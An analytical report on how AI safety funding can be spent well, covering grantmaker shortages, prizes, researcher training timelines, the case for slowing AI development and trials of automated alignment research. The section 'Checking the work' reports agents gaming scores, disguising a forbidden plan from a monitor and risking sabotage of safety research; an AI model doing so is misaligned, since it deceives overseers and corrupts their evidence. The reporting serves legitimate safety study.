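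Larger grants also let each grantmaker give out more money. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A funder's giving can therefore grow much faster than its staff, though this does little to help small and unfamiliar groups.

### Paying for results

In 2026 an entrant in an essay competition on how to handle the coming donations proposed a different way around the shortage: funders should also name the results they want and pay anyone who achieves them. The entrant argues that even with three times as many grantmakers, the amount of money that can be spent well would still depend on their labour. The entrant claims no expertise in managing funds, and most of the essay's examples come from other fields.

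The largest proposal is a prize of at least $100 million. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless car that could complete a desert course, and none did. The next year it doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a similar course. Anyone could see whether a car had finished. The essay doesn't give an equivalent for AI safety, and it is hard to think of one for alignment. People most want a system more capable than they are to behave well in situations nobody can test, and no judge can observe that in advance.

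For a narrower prize, judges could train a hidden goal into a model and pay the first team to find it, but the winning method might work only on planted goals. A prize for proving a mathematical conjecture would be easier to judge, since experts can check a proof. But someone would first have to find a conjecture whose proof would make real systems safer, which takes the same research taste that employers say is scarce.

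The essay also proposes bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific pieces of work, such as reproducing a paper's main claim or building a working benchmark. These results are the easiest to specify, but somebody still has to check each one. Spending $100 million a year this way would mean paying 200 to 2,000 bounties annually, so reviewing would take up much of the labour saved in choosing projects.

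Bengio and his co-authors also recommend advance market commitments, or promises to buy, which worked well for pneumococcal vaccines. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise the vaccines for poor countries, and by 2024 the programme had immunised more than 225 million children. Manufacturers had to meet safety and efficacy standards that the funders had set beforehand.

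For AI safety, the essay suggests subsidising secure computing clusters, third-party audits, and tools for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Security engineers could probably write a specification for a cluster, but the subsidy would then fund security rather than alignment. Interpretability has no accepted test, comparable to a clinical trial, of whether a tool has found a model's real goals. If donors paid according to how much AI companies used a tool, they might reward tools for being convenient rather than for finding those goals.

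Regranting avoids the problem of specifying results. A funder gives budgets to several people, who choose the grants themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar when it hires people from the field for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. Both approaches quickly add people who can judge proposals, and bring in views that a single large funder may not share. But many of the people best able to judge alignment proposals are researchers, so some of the time they spend on grantmaking would come out of their research. Muehlhauser also wonders whether grantmakers with more time and context would make the same choices.

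Funding new founders is similar, because donors choose people before there are results to judge. Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious AI safety projects, and it thinks many of them work at AI companies. In autumn 2026 MATS opened its first track for founders and field-builders. The competition essay recommends copying Y Combinator, a start-up programme that saves negotiating time by investing a standard $500,000 in each of the 250 to 300 companies in a batch.

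A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety undervalues founders* doubted that many new founders would succeed. They have to make hard judgments about research without a mentor, often get no clear sign when they are wrong, and may end up running a mediocre organisation. Y Combinator eventually learns from customers which of its companies are good, whereas an alignment nonprofit can continue for as long as its funders like it. Standard terms would therefore save work on the first grant, but funders would still face the difficult decision at renewal.

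### Pay and retention

AI companies already employ many of the experienced people the field needs, and hiring them is faster than training new people. Higher salaries help nonprofits compete for them, but few can match the shares that companies offer. The Anthropic listing might make it easier to recruit from the company, since employees who have sold shares can better afford a lower salary. But the listing might also give employees a reason to stay if they expect the shares they still hold, or have yet to earn, to keep rising in value.

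Some people trained with philanthropic support also go to AI companies. One group of MATS mentors comes mainly from Anthropic, and the fellows they mentor often take jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. This still helps alignment if the fellows work on it there, but it does less to fill vacancies at nonprofits.

Government institutes seem to have trouble keeping the staff they recruit. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the US and British institutes had struggled with this. The article doesn't give figures for departures or explain how much of the problem is pay. Coefficient paid for one of the clearest cases, the move of the British institute's alignment team to Resolution. The institute now has to rebuild a team in the same tight market.

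### How long money takes to ease the shortage

People who think money is the limit can answer that much of the talent shortage comes from a lack of pay, training or compute. Higher pay can attract people from industry, more training places can produce new researchers, and more compute can help existing researchers get more done. On this view, money solves the problem after a delay. The dates MATS gives for its autumn 2026 cohort allow a rough estimate of that delay.

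| Stage | Date | Months after applications open |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | 12 May 2026 | 0 |
| Applicants receive decisions | Late July to early August 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Fellowship begins | 28 September 2026 | 4.5 |
| Fellowship ends | 4 December 2026 | 7 |
| Funded extension of 6 to 12 months ends | June to December 2027 | 13 to 19 |

MATS accepts about 80 percent of the fellows who apply for the extension. If it takes another three to six months to approve a grant, hire programme staff and choose mentors before applications open, a donation would take about 16 to 25 months to produce a junior researcher with a full course of training. Some results would come sooner, because fellows do research during the programme. In the alumni survey, 36 percent of respondents from the eighth and latest cohort had published something since MATS, compared with 73 percent from the seventh.

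If Anthropic shareholders donated as soon as most of them could sell their shares, in May 2027, the first researchers trained with that money would finish between September 2028 and June 2029. Expanding an existing cohort could save a few months, as long as there were enough good mentors.

Training people to lead research normally takes longer, and MATS publishes no figures on how long. A few alumni have been exceptionally quick. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus both went through MATS, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Both organisations started in 2023, about two years after MATS. Most fellows will probably need several years before they can supervise others.

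Higher pay should help organisations recruit people who are already senior, which avoids the training delay. Coefficient's vacancies suggest that a large budget isn't always enough. It has money to hire and still ends recruitment rounds with posts unfilled, though it doesn't say how many candidates turned it down over pay and how many it rejected.

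## The view that time counts for more than money

Even with enough money and enough good researchers, alignment research may take many years, because some research cannot start until other research has finished. People who think time is the main limit expect alignment to benefit more from very capable AI arriving later than from a larger budget.

### Parallel and serial work

Researchers can divide parallel work among themselves. A hundred people can each test a different model for deceptive behaviour in about the time one person needs to test one. In serial work, each step depends on the one before, so extra people do little to speed up, for example, a proof that depends on a definition nobody has found yet.

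*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can build a second factory and double its output, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Even then, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

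In Trammell's model, the useful amount of research is the smaller of the people and equipment available and the amount of them that existing tools and organisation can put to work at once. Money can raise both. Resolution's plan to put researchers from several areas in one building is an attempt to raise the second. But some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and buying more chips lets researchers run more experiments at once without shortening any of them.

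Trammell, writing about research and development in general and AI development in particular, thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than limits on how much work can be done in parallel. If alignment is a typical field, that counts against the view that time is the main limit.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, thinks an unusually large share of alignment work must be done in sequence. In an example with invented numbers, aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as the best people at all intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are for separate five-year projects, which 180 people could do at the same time. The other 100 are for four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join them. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings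 it two years closer leaves too little time for the long projects, even if it also completes all the five-year ones.

With these numbers, 40 people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long projects and 36 doing the short ones in turn. Twenty people would need 50 years, so funding to double the staff from 20 to 40 would halve the time. Funding to increase it from 40 to 4,000 would not shorten the time further. In the earlier production function, λ is 1 up to 40 people and 0 after that.

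Soares adds that, more realistically, perhaps 10 percent of researchers would do the job correctly, and only half the time. That raises the number of people needed from 40 to 800, slightly more than the 750 or so who may now work in technical AI safety. So even in his pessimistic view, whether more funding helps depends on how many of today's researchers are doing the right work.

He has also argued that the efforts of alignment researchers don't combine into faster progress, because a skilled newcomer usually starts a new research direction instead of speeding up someone else's. If every direction takes decades, ten such newcomers would start ten more directions, each of which would also take decades.

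More directions would still help somewhat, since one of them may turn out to be short. Suppose any one direction would solve the problem, and each is equally likely to take any length of time from 20 to 40 years. A single direction takes 30 years on average, the fastest of four takes 24, and the fastest of nine takes 22. If each direction instead has the same chance of success every year, however long people have already worked on it, doubling the number of directions halves the expected wait. Some supporters of more funding make this second assumption about inventions.

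Soares expects most of the serial work to be in theory. Many people can observe how current models behave, but finding the right concepts may take one person years of thought, as he believes it did for general relativity. He also thinks fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, which only the next generation of researchers replaces. If alignment needed three rounds of this, five years would not be enough, however many researchers the field had.

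Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, and one reader objected that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers could help once someone does. The practical success of AI companies' methods so far gives the engineering view some support. Soares offers no measurements, and his figure of 25 years is an illustration that he calls optimistic.

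### Comparing more people with more time

The author of an open letter asking for more government spending on alignment has put people and time into one rough formula:

A = √N × ∫₀ᵀ f_T(t) dt

A is the total alignment progress made before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. N is the number of trained experts, T is the time available, and f_T(t) is how productive alignment work is at time t, given what AI systems can do by then. The integral adds up that productivity over the whole period. If productivity stays constant, the formula becomes:

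A = T√N

Doubling the number of experts multiplies progress by √2, or about 1.4, while doubling the time multiplies it by 2. The author expects a delay to also give more people time to become experts. If the time and the number of experts both double, progress rises by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. Matching that without a delay would take eight times as many experts, because √8 equals 2√2.

This is the production function from the start with λ at 0.5, added up over the years. The 0.5 is a guess, based on the idea that more people sometimes find things sooner but that some work takes time anyway. Other values of λ change the comparison a great deal:

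| λ | Progress when researchers double | Researchers needed to match twice the time | Researchers needed to match twice the time and twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 16 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |

The author also assumes that doubling the funding doubles the number of experts, and the simple formula leaves out the time it takes to train them. If superintelligence is four years away and the new people start work after two, doubling the field multiplies total progress by only 1.2 instead of 1.4. Delaying superintelligence involves no such lag, because people who are already trained can use the extra time.

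### The cost of delay

The formula gives more weight to time than to money, but its author still recommends campaigning for both because delay costs far more. Doubling the available time might mean holding AI companies back by ten years, which the author guessed would cost them $5,000 billion in expected value. It would also require the United States and China to agree. Increasing funding eightfold meant raising AI safety spending from about $0.2 billion a year to $1.6 billion, at a time when the US military budget was about $800 billion.

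Both sides of that comparison have grown. Philanthropic AI safety funding may reach $1.8 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. The author used $235 billion for four big technology companies. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with the newer figures. It is not a published estimate, and it assumes that the cost of delay has grown in line with the companies' capital spending.

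| | Author's figures | 2026 figures (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety spending a year | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Four companies' capital spending a year | $235 billion | $725 billion |
| Capital spending per dollar of safety spending | about $1,200 | about $400 |
| Extra cost of eight times the safety funding, over ten years | $14 billion | $126 billion |
| Cost of a ten-year delay | $5,000 billion | about $15,400 billion |
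| Cost of delay divided by cost of funding | about 360 | about 120 |

Delay remains far more expensive, but the ratio has fallen by two thirds because safety funding has grown faster than the companies' spending. If safety funding in 2026 is only $1 billion, the ratio is about 220. These figures exclude AI companies' own spending on safety and the benefits that people would lose during a delay, such as earlier medical treatments.

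The ratio is also of little help in deciding what a donor should do, since donors would pay for the grants while AI companies and their customers would bear most of the cost of a delay. A donor can pay for research directly, but can only promote a slowdown by paying people to argue for one. Eight times as many researchers would mean a technical field of about 6,000 people, and training them would take years.

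Recruitment looks less attractive over a shorter period. If three years remain, one extra year raises total progress by a third. Achieving the same gain by recruiting would take 78 percent more researchers, working for all three years. At the 21 percent annual growth seen up to 2025, the field would need about three years just to reach that size.

### The case for slowing down

Slower development also gives researchers more time with each generation of AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that a race makes development twice as fast. New models then replace each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. At every level of capability, the field will on average have made less safety progress than at the slower pace. If the risks rise with capability, that makes development more dangerous.

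People who hold this view also argue that a race would draw people and computing power away from safety and make much safety research less useful. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if someone can hold the model back when the results are bad, and a company or country in a race has strong reasons not to do so.

The best-known recent call for a slowdown comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators checking that they do.

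Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the extra time would go to alignment, interpretability, testing and more reliable operations within the companies.

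Amodei gives no estimate of how much alignment progress a year would bring. He also has a commercial interest in a slowdown that applies to his competitors too, and he says a coordinated one would let developers keep their commercial advantage. Still, he is arguing for limits on his own company's main product, and his staff have access to the models he wants to study.

In the follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much time this would gain.

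| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, and they assume the waiting period applies throughout the rapid progress. Even so, they are well under an extra year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't lead China by nearly that much, so he expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement.

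### When the extra time comes

In its full form, the formula above allows alignment work to become more productive as AI systems improve. The value of an extra year then depends on when it comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI passes through three stages of one year each, and that a year of alignment work produces 1 unit of progress in the first stage, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. An extra year in the first stage raises the total from 7 to 8, while an extra year in the third raises it to 11.

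Late work will probably be more productive because researchers can study systems closer to the ones they worry about and use those systems to do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the resulting objection that slower AI development also slows alignment if alignment progress depends on better models. Their point about each generation still holds, however. In the example, making every stage last two years doubles the total to 14. Researchers take longer to reach the productive stage, but they then have twice as long to work in it.

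That result assumes researchers learn as much in their second year with a model as in their first. If they learn most of what they can within a few months, extra time with it is worth much less. A slowdown also has to last into the later stages. Rules that work now might collapse once countries think they are close to superintelligence. And if an early slowdown applies only to the leading developers, competitors catch up, and the leaders have less time to be careful when it matters most.

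An analysis limited to the interests of people alive today found that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully. A longer delay is worse for these people because some would die before AI could help them. A badly run pause could also do more harm than good, according to the same analysis.

A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project examined when to work on risks to humanity's survival. It argued that early research often addresses the wrong problem, duplicates what others would have done anyway, or would have been easier with later tools. By its estimate, specific research done at the time could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. The essay recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth, training and choosing a direction. An hour spent recruiting people early on might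 produce a hundred extra hours of work later.

The Global Priorities Project essay listed serial work as a reason to start early, but presented it as the least certain item on the list because examples from business suggested a lead time of two years at most. The essay's advice also depended on a long wait for roughly human-level AI. In a survey it cited, the median date for an even chance of such AI was 2040. If Coefficient's staff are right that transformative AI may be a few years away, the period for specific research has already begun, and it makes less sense to delay that research until better tools exist.

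### Time without researchers

A delay helps alignment only if people use it. The simple formula gives time more weight than money partly because it assumes that someone pays the researchers for every extra year. Suppose instead that donors have a fixed sum M to spend before superintelligence arrives. Spread over T years, it pays for a number of researchers proportional to M ÷ T, and T√N becomes:

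A ∝ √(M × T)

If λ is 0.5, doubling the time on a fixed budget multiplies progress by about 1.4, the same as doubling the money over a fixed time. For example, six billion dollars can pay for a certain number of researchers for three years, or half as many for six, and the smaller group makes about 1.4 times as much progress in total. If λ were above 0.5, money would count for more than time.

In practice, new money would probably arrive during a slowdown, but the slowdown could also reduce the amount. Much of the expected philanthropy depends on AI companies' share prices, which could fall if governments restrict what those companies sell. In the original formula, the number of researchers would have to fall by three quarters to cancel out the benefit of doubling the time.

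More time also makes some donations more useful. Researchers trained with money from the Anthropic listing may finish their training too late to help if superintelligence arrives in 2028. An extra year or two would let them contribute.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, also defends funding both technical research and campaigns for restraint. He thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and hopes AI systems will do much of the work, but he expects even those systems to need time. He disagrees with people who want the field to give up technical research and campaign almost entirely for restraint. He also warns that shutting down nearly all AI development could prevent the alignment research that the delay was meant to allow.

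### Evidence that could settle the question

Soares and Amodei both want more time, but their reasons imply different histories of the field. If Soares is right, important alignment results should depend on long chains of earlier results, with years between steps, while if Amodei is right, many should have appeared soon after a new model made them possible. Results that needed neither a long chain of earlier results nor a new model could have come earlier with more funding, which would support the view that money is the limit.

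A historian of the field could check this by identifying, for each of the most important alignment results of the past ten years, the earlier findings it used and the weakest model that would have worked. Repeating old experiments on older models would identify the weakest model fairly cheaply. Judging which results were important would be harder, since researchers disagree about what counts as progress. Neither Soares nor Amodei offers evidence of this kind.

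Trammell suggests an experiment to measure the limits of parallel work directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then test whether better coordination tools raised that limit. The same experiment with an alignment problem, such as finding a hidden goal planted in a model, would give a first estimate of λ for that kind of work. Researchers would learn less about the search for new concepts, which Soares expects to take longest and which nobody can yet turn into a well-defined problem.

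## The view that computing power can stand in for scarce researchers

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing code and running experiments. If they can do alignment research, funders can buy research labour by paying for the computing power that runs them. It takes about 16 to 25 months for a donation to produce a trained junior researcher, but a group with enough credit at an AI company can start a hundred agents in an afternoon. People who expect this to work think hiring will no longer limit how much funders can spend.

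The number of researchers in the production function would then include agents, and it could grow as fast as the budget. The exponent λ would still matter, because many copies of one model may have much the same ideas, in which case later copies add little.

### Resolution's case for automating now

Resolution, whose $160 million grant pays for compute as well as people, bases its case on two recent changes. Since late 2025, coding agents have become good enough to run experiments. In 2026, AI models began to make progress in mathematical research and disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

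Agents can produce many experiments that only seem to show progress, so an organisation that uses them needs ways to discard bad results. Resolution thinks theory provides one, because a proof, or even a rough attempt at one, is better evidence of whether a direction is promising than hundreds of experiments. Its proofs will describe simplified versions of AI training, so it will still have to test their conclusions on real models.

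Agents are much weaker at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Resolution plans to leave those choices to experienced people for now and collect data on how they choose, so models can learn from it. It expects much of the early work to be ordinary engineering, such as tools that let one model check its results against a model from another family.

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation that works very well, which would use a lot of compute. If its early research succeeds, it may try to raise at least ten times the $100 million to $150 million it first aimed for. Automation could therefore greatly increase the amount of money the field can use, since one organisation of 40 to 80 people might find a use for more than $1 billion.

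### Trials on problems with a score

The best evidence for this view comes from problems where a computer can score each attempt. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The task stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

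Two of the authors spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including compute. Anthropic later put the cost of its human researchers at $150 an hour. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for a week would cost about $17,000 before compute. The agents therefore scored far higher for roughly the same money.

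When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspected they had adapted the idea badly.

A larger trial followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. The study appears on Anthropic's blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

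| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
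| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others searched for a method for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed an idea, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and code. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and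 didn't let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the failures, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's abilities.

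Chen and his co-authors don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents had roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of that many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and people closed 20 percent, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

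Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that eight hours of one researcher's time would cost. At the earlier trial's price of $22 an hour, which includes compute, $1 million would buy about 45,000 agent-hours, compared with 6,700 hours of researchers' time. The cost of a useful result also depends on how many of the agents' findings hold up and how long people take to check them.

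When Chen and colleagues started the agents from a human idea, the results were no better. For problems like these, ideas no longer seem scarce. Wen and his co-authors think people's main task is now to design good tests. But they found that giving each agent a different broad direction helped a lot, because otherwise the agents converged on a few approaches. The agents in the August trial also converged, with 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy using the same basic technique, but their scores kept rising.

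The August study also included a more realistic test. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet had been working to improve the score on that audit. The released model's training also had to address problems outside the ten failures.

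A third positive trial, reported in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Independent replications would be valuable because Anthropic sells access to the agents tested. The teams have released their code.

### Trials on open questions

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

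The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of hours of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and settled for narrow negative findings. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents added caveats to their claims, although they had time to start again.

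More money would probably not have prevented either paper's rejection. The agents left about 60 percent or more of their model budgets unspent, so each rejected paper cost around $1,000 to $1,200 in model use. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days. Running out of money partly explains its thin experiments, but the agent also made many of the same mistakes as the first agents.

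Two papers are a small sample, and only the one about personas bears directly on alignment. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclosed this. The agents did even worse in pilot runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, so newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

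### Checking the work

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two kinds of trial might turn out so differently. They call a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria and experts may disagree. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

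Bowkis and his co-authors think that even agents that aren't trying to do harm could produce a convincing but wrong case that a system is safe. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three studies has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All three would miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they shared a single blind spot, and more studies with that blind spot would not help. Two of the co-authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution, so the organisation is spending heavily on automation with this problem in mind.

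Checking also limits how much research each experienced person can oversee. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 10 of them for checking the results. If agents do the other 90 hours, the researcher can complete ten times as many projects. But if only one in five of the agents' results is sound, the researcher spends 50 hours checking for each good one and completes only twice as many. Making the agents cheaper doesn't reduce the checking time. Senior researchers are best able to check fuzzy work, and organisations already struggle to find them.

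Checking may be easier when people can still follow the work. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify their agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. They expect checking to become harder if agents learn only to raise a score.

The agents may also be misaligned. In the August trial, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on reading their reasoning, which Anthropic warns may not work with future models. In the spring trial, agents worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had expected.

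Running many agents together may make this worse. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Bowkis et al. list deliberate sabotage as a separate danger, in which an agent with a hidden goal undermines the research meant to reveal that goal. Paying for more such agents would give researchers more false results.

Money also can't always buy access to the best agents. Kirgis and his co-authors could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, though they were still trying to get access. If companies keep their best research agents to themselves, outside funders will have to rely on weaker ones.

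### Spending now or later

If research labour is getting cheaper, funders may do better to save some of their money. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the 2014 essay from the previous section, Toby Ord recommends building up the field first and leaving most direct research until later. His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which he calls nearsightedness.

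Ord also favours building up flexible resources, such as money and supporters, because they keep their value if the danger turns out to be different from what was expected. Some direct research still has to come early to show whether the risk is real and to attract academics. Cheap research agents strengthen the case for delaying direct research, but it takes time to develop better tests and train people to judge results, and both would make the agents more useful when they arrive.

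Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the question into a mathematical model. A single funder decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influencing AI developers, and how much to save. With influence and some other features left out, the model is:

M′ = rM − x

R′ = x^η

M is the funder's money, r is its rate of return, and x is yearly spending. R is the stock of research, and ′ denotes change per year. If η is below 1, returns diminish. As R grows, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The goal is to find the spending plan that gives the best chance of success across all the dates when AGI might arrive.

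The full model has around 40 inputs, including the difficulty of making AI safe, the growth of donations and the risk of other catastrophes. Cook set η at 0.3 for research, so doubling spending produces 23 percent more research a year. He gave a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6. He said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, and sometimes only five minutes.

The model's recommended spending rate is between 5 and 35 percent of capital a year, while actual spending was at most about 3 percent. The table shows the average recommended rate for 2022 to 2030. The ranges reflect slightly different figures in different parts of the essay.

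| Median AGI arrival | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6 to 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5 to 9% |

If advanced AI arrives early, the funder does better to spend quickly at every level of difficulty, and the case for this is strongest when safety is hard. If AI arrives later and safety is hard, the funder does better to save until it can afford enough research to make a real difference. The recommended plan usually raised the chance of success by 5 to 15 percent compared with spending only the returns on the capital. When capital grows more slowly, the recommended rate of spending is lower because less new money will replace what the funder spends.

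In the model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, spending peaks after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. A commenter on the paper's EA Forum copy asked whether that was a reason to reject the model. The peak can come this late because the funder's capital keeps growing and AGI may well arrive after its most likely date.

Another reason for caution is that savings in the model grow smoothly and never disappear. The authors estimated that donors in their community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the following month.

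Cook and Corlouer also treated research and AI capabilities as independent, though they knew that AI assistants might speed up research. Users can represent this speedup by making research cheaper over time. Cook and Corlouer didn't expect it to change the results much, but they were writing in 2022, before AI agents could do research for a few dollars an hour.

An example with invented numbers shows how cheaper labour could change the decision. A funder has $10 million, which buys 10 units of research today. In two years, AI agents will cut the price of research to a quarter of what it is now. If transformative AI arrives before then, any saved money is useless. The table gives the average amount of research under four plans.

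| Plan | No early arrival | 30% chance of early arrival | 80% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save everything, and research groups can use it all later | 40 | 28 | 8 |
| Save everything, but groups have grown too little to use more than a quarter | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Spend $1 million now on building groups that can use the other $9 million later | 36 | 25 | 7 |

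Saving is better than spending everything now if the chance of early arrival is below 75 percent and research groups can use the money later. If the groups haven't grown enough by then, saving loses most of its advantage, but spending a small part of the money now on people and organisations restores most of it. With diminishing returns, the funder would also want to pay for some research now, because the first dollars spent in each period achieve the most.

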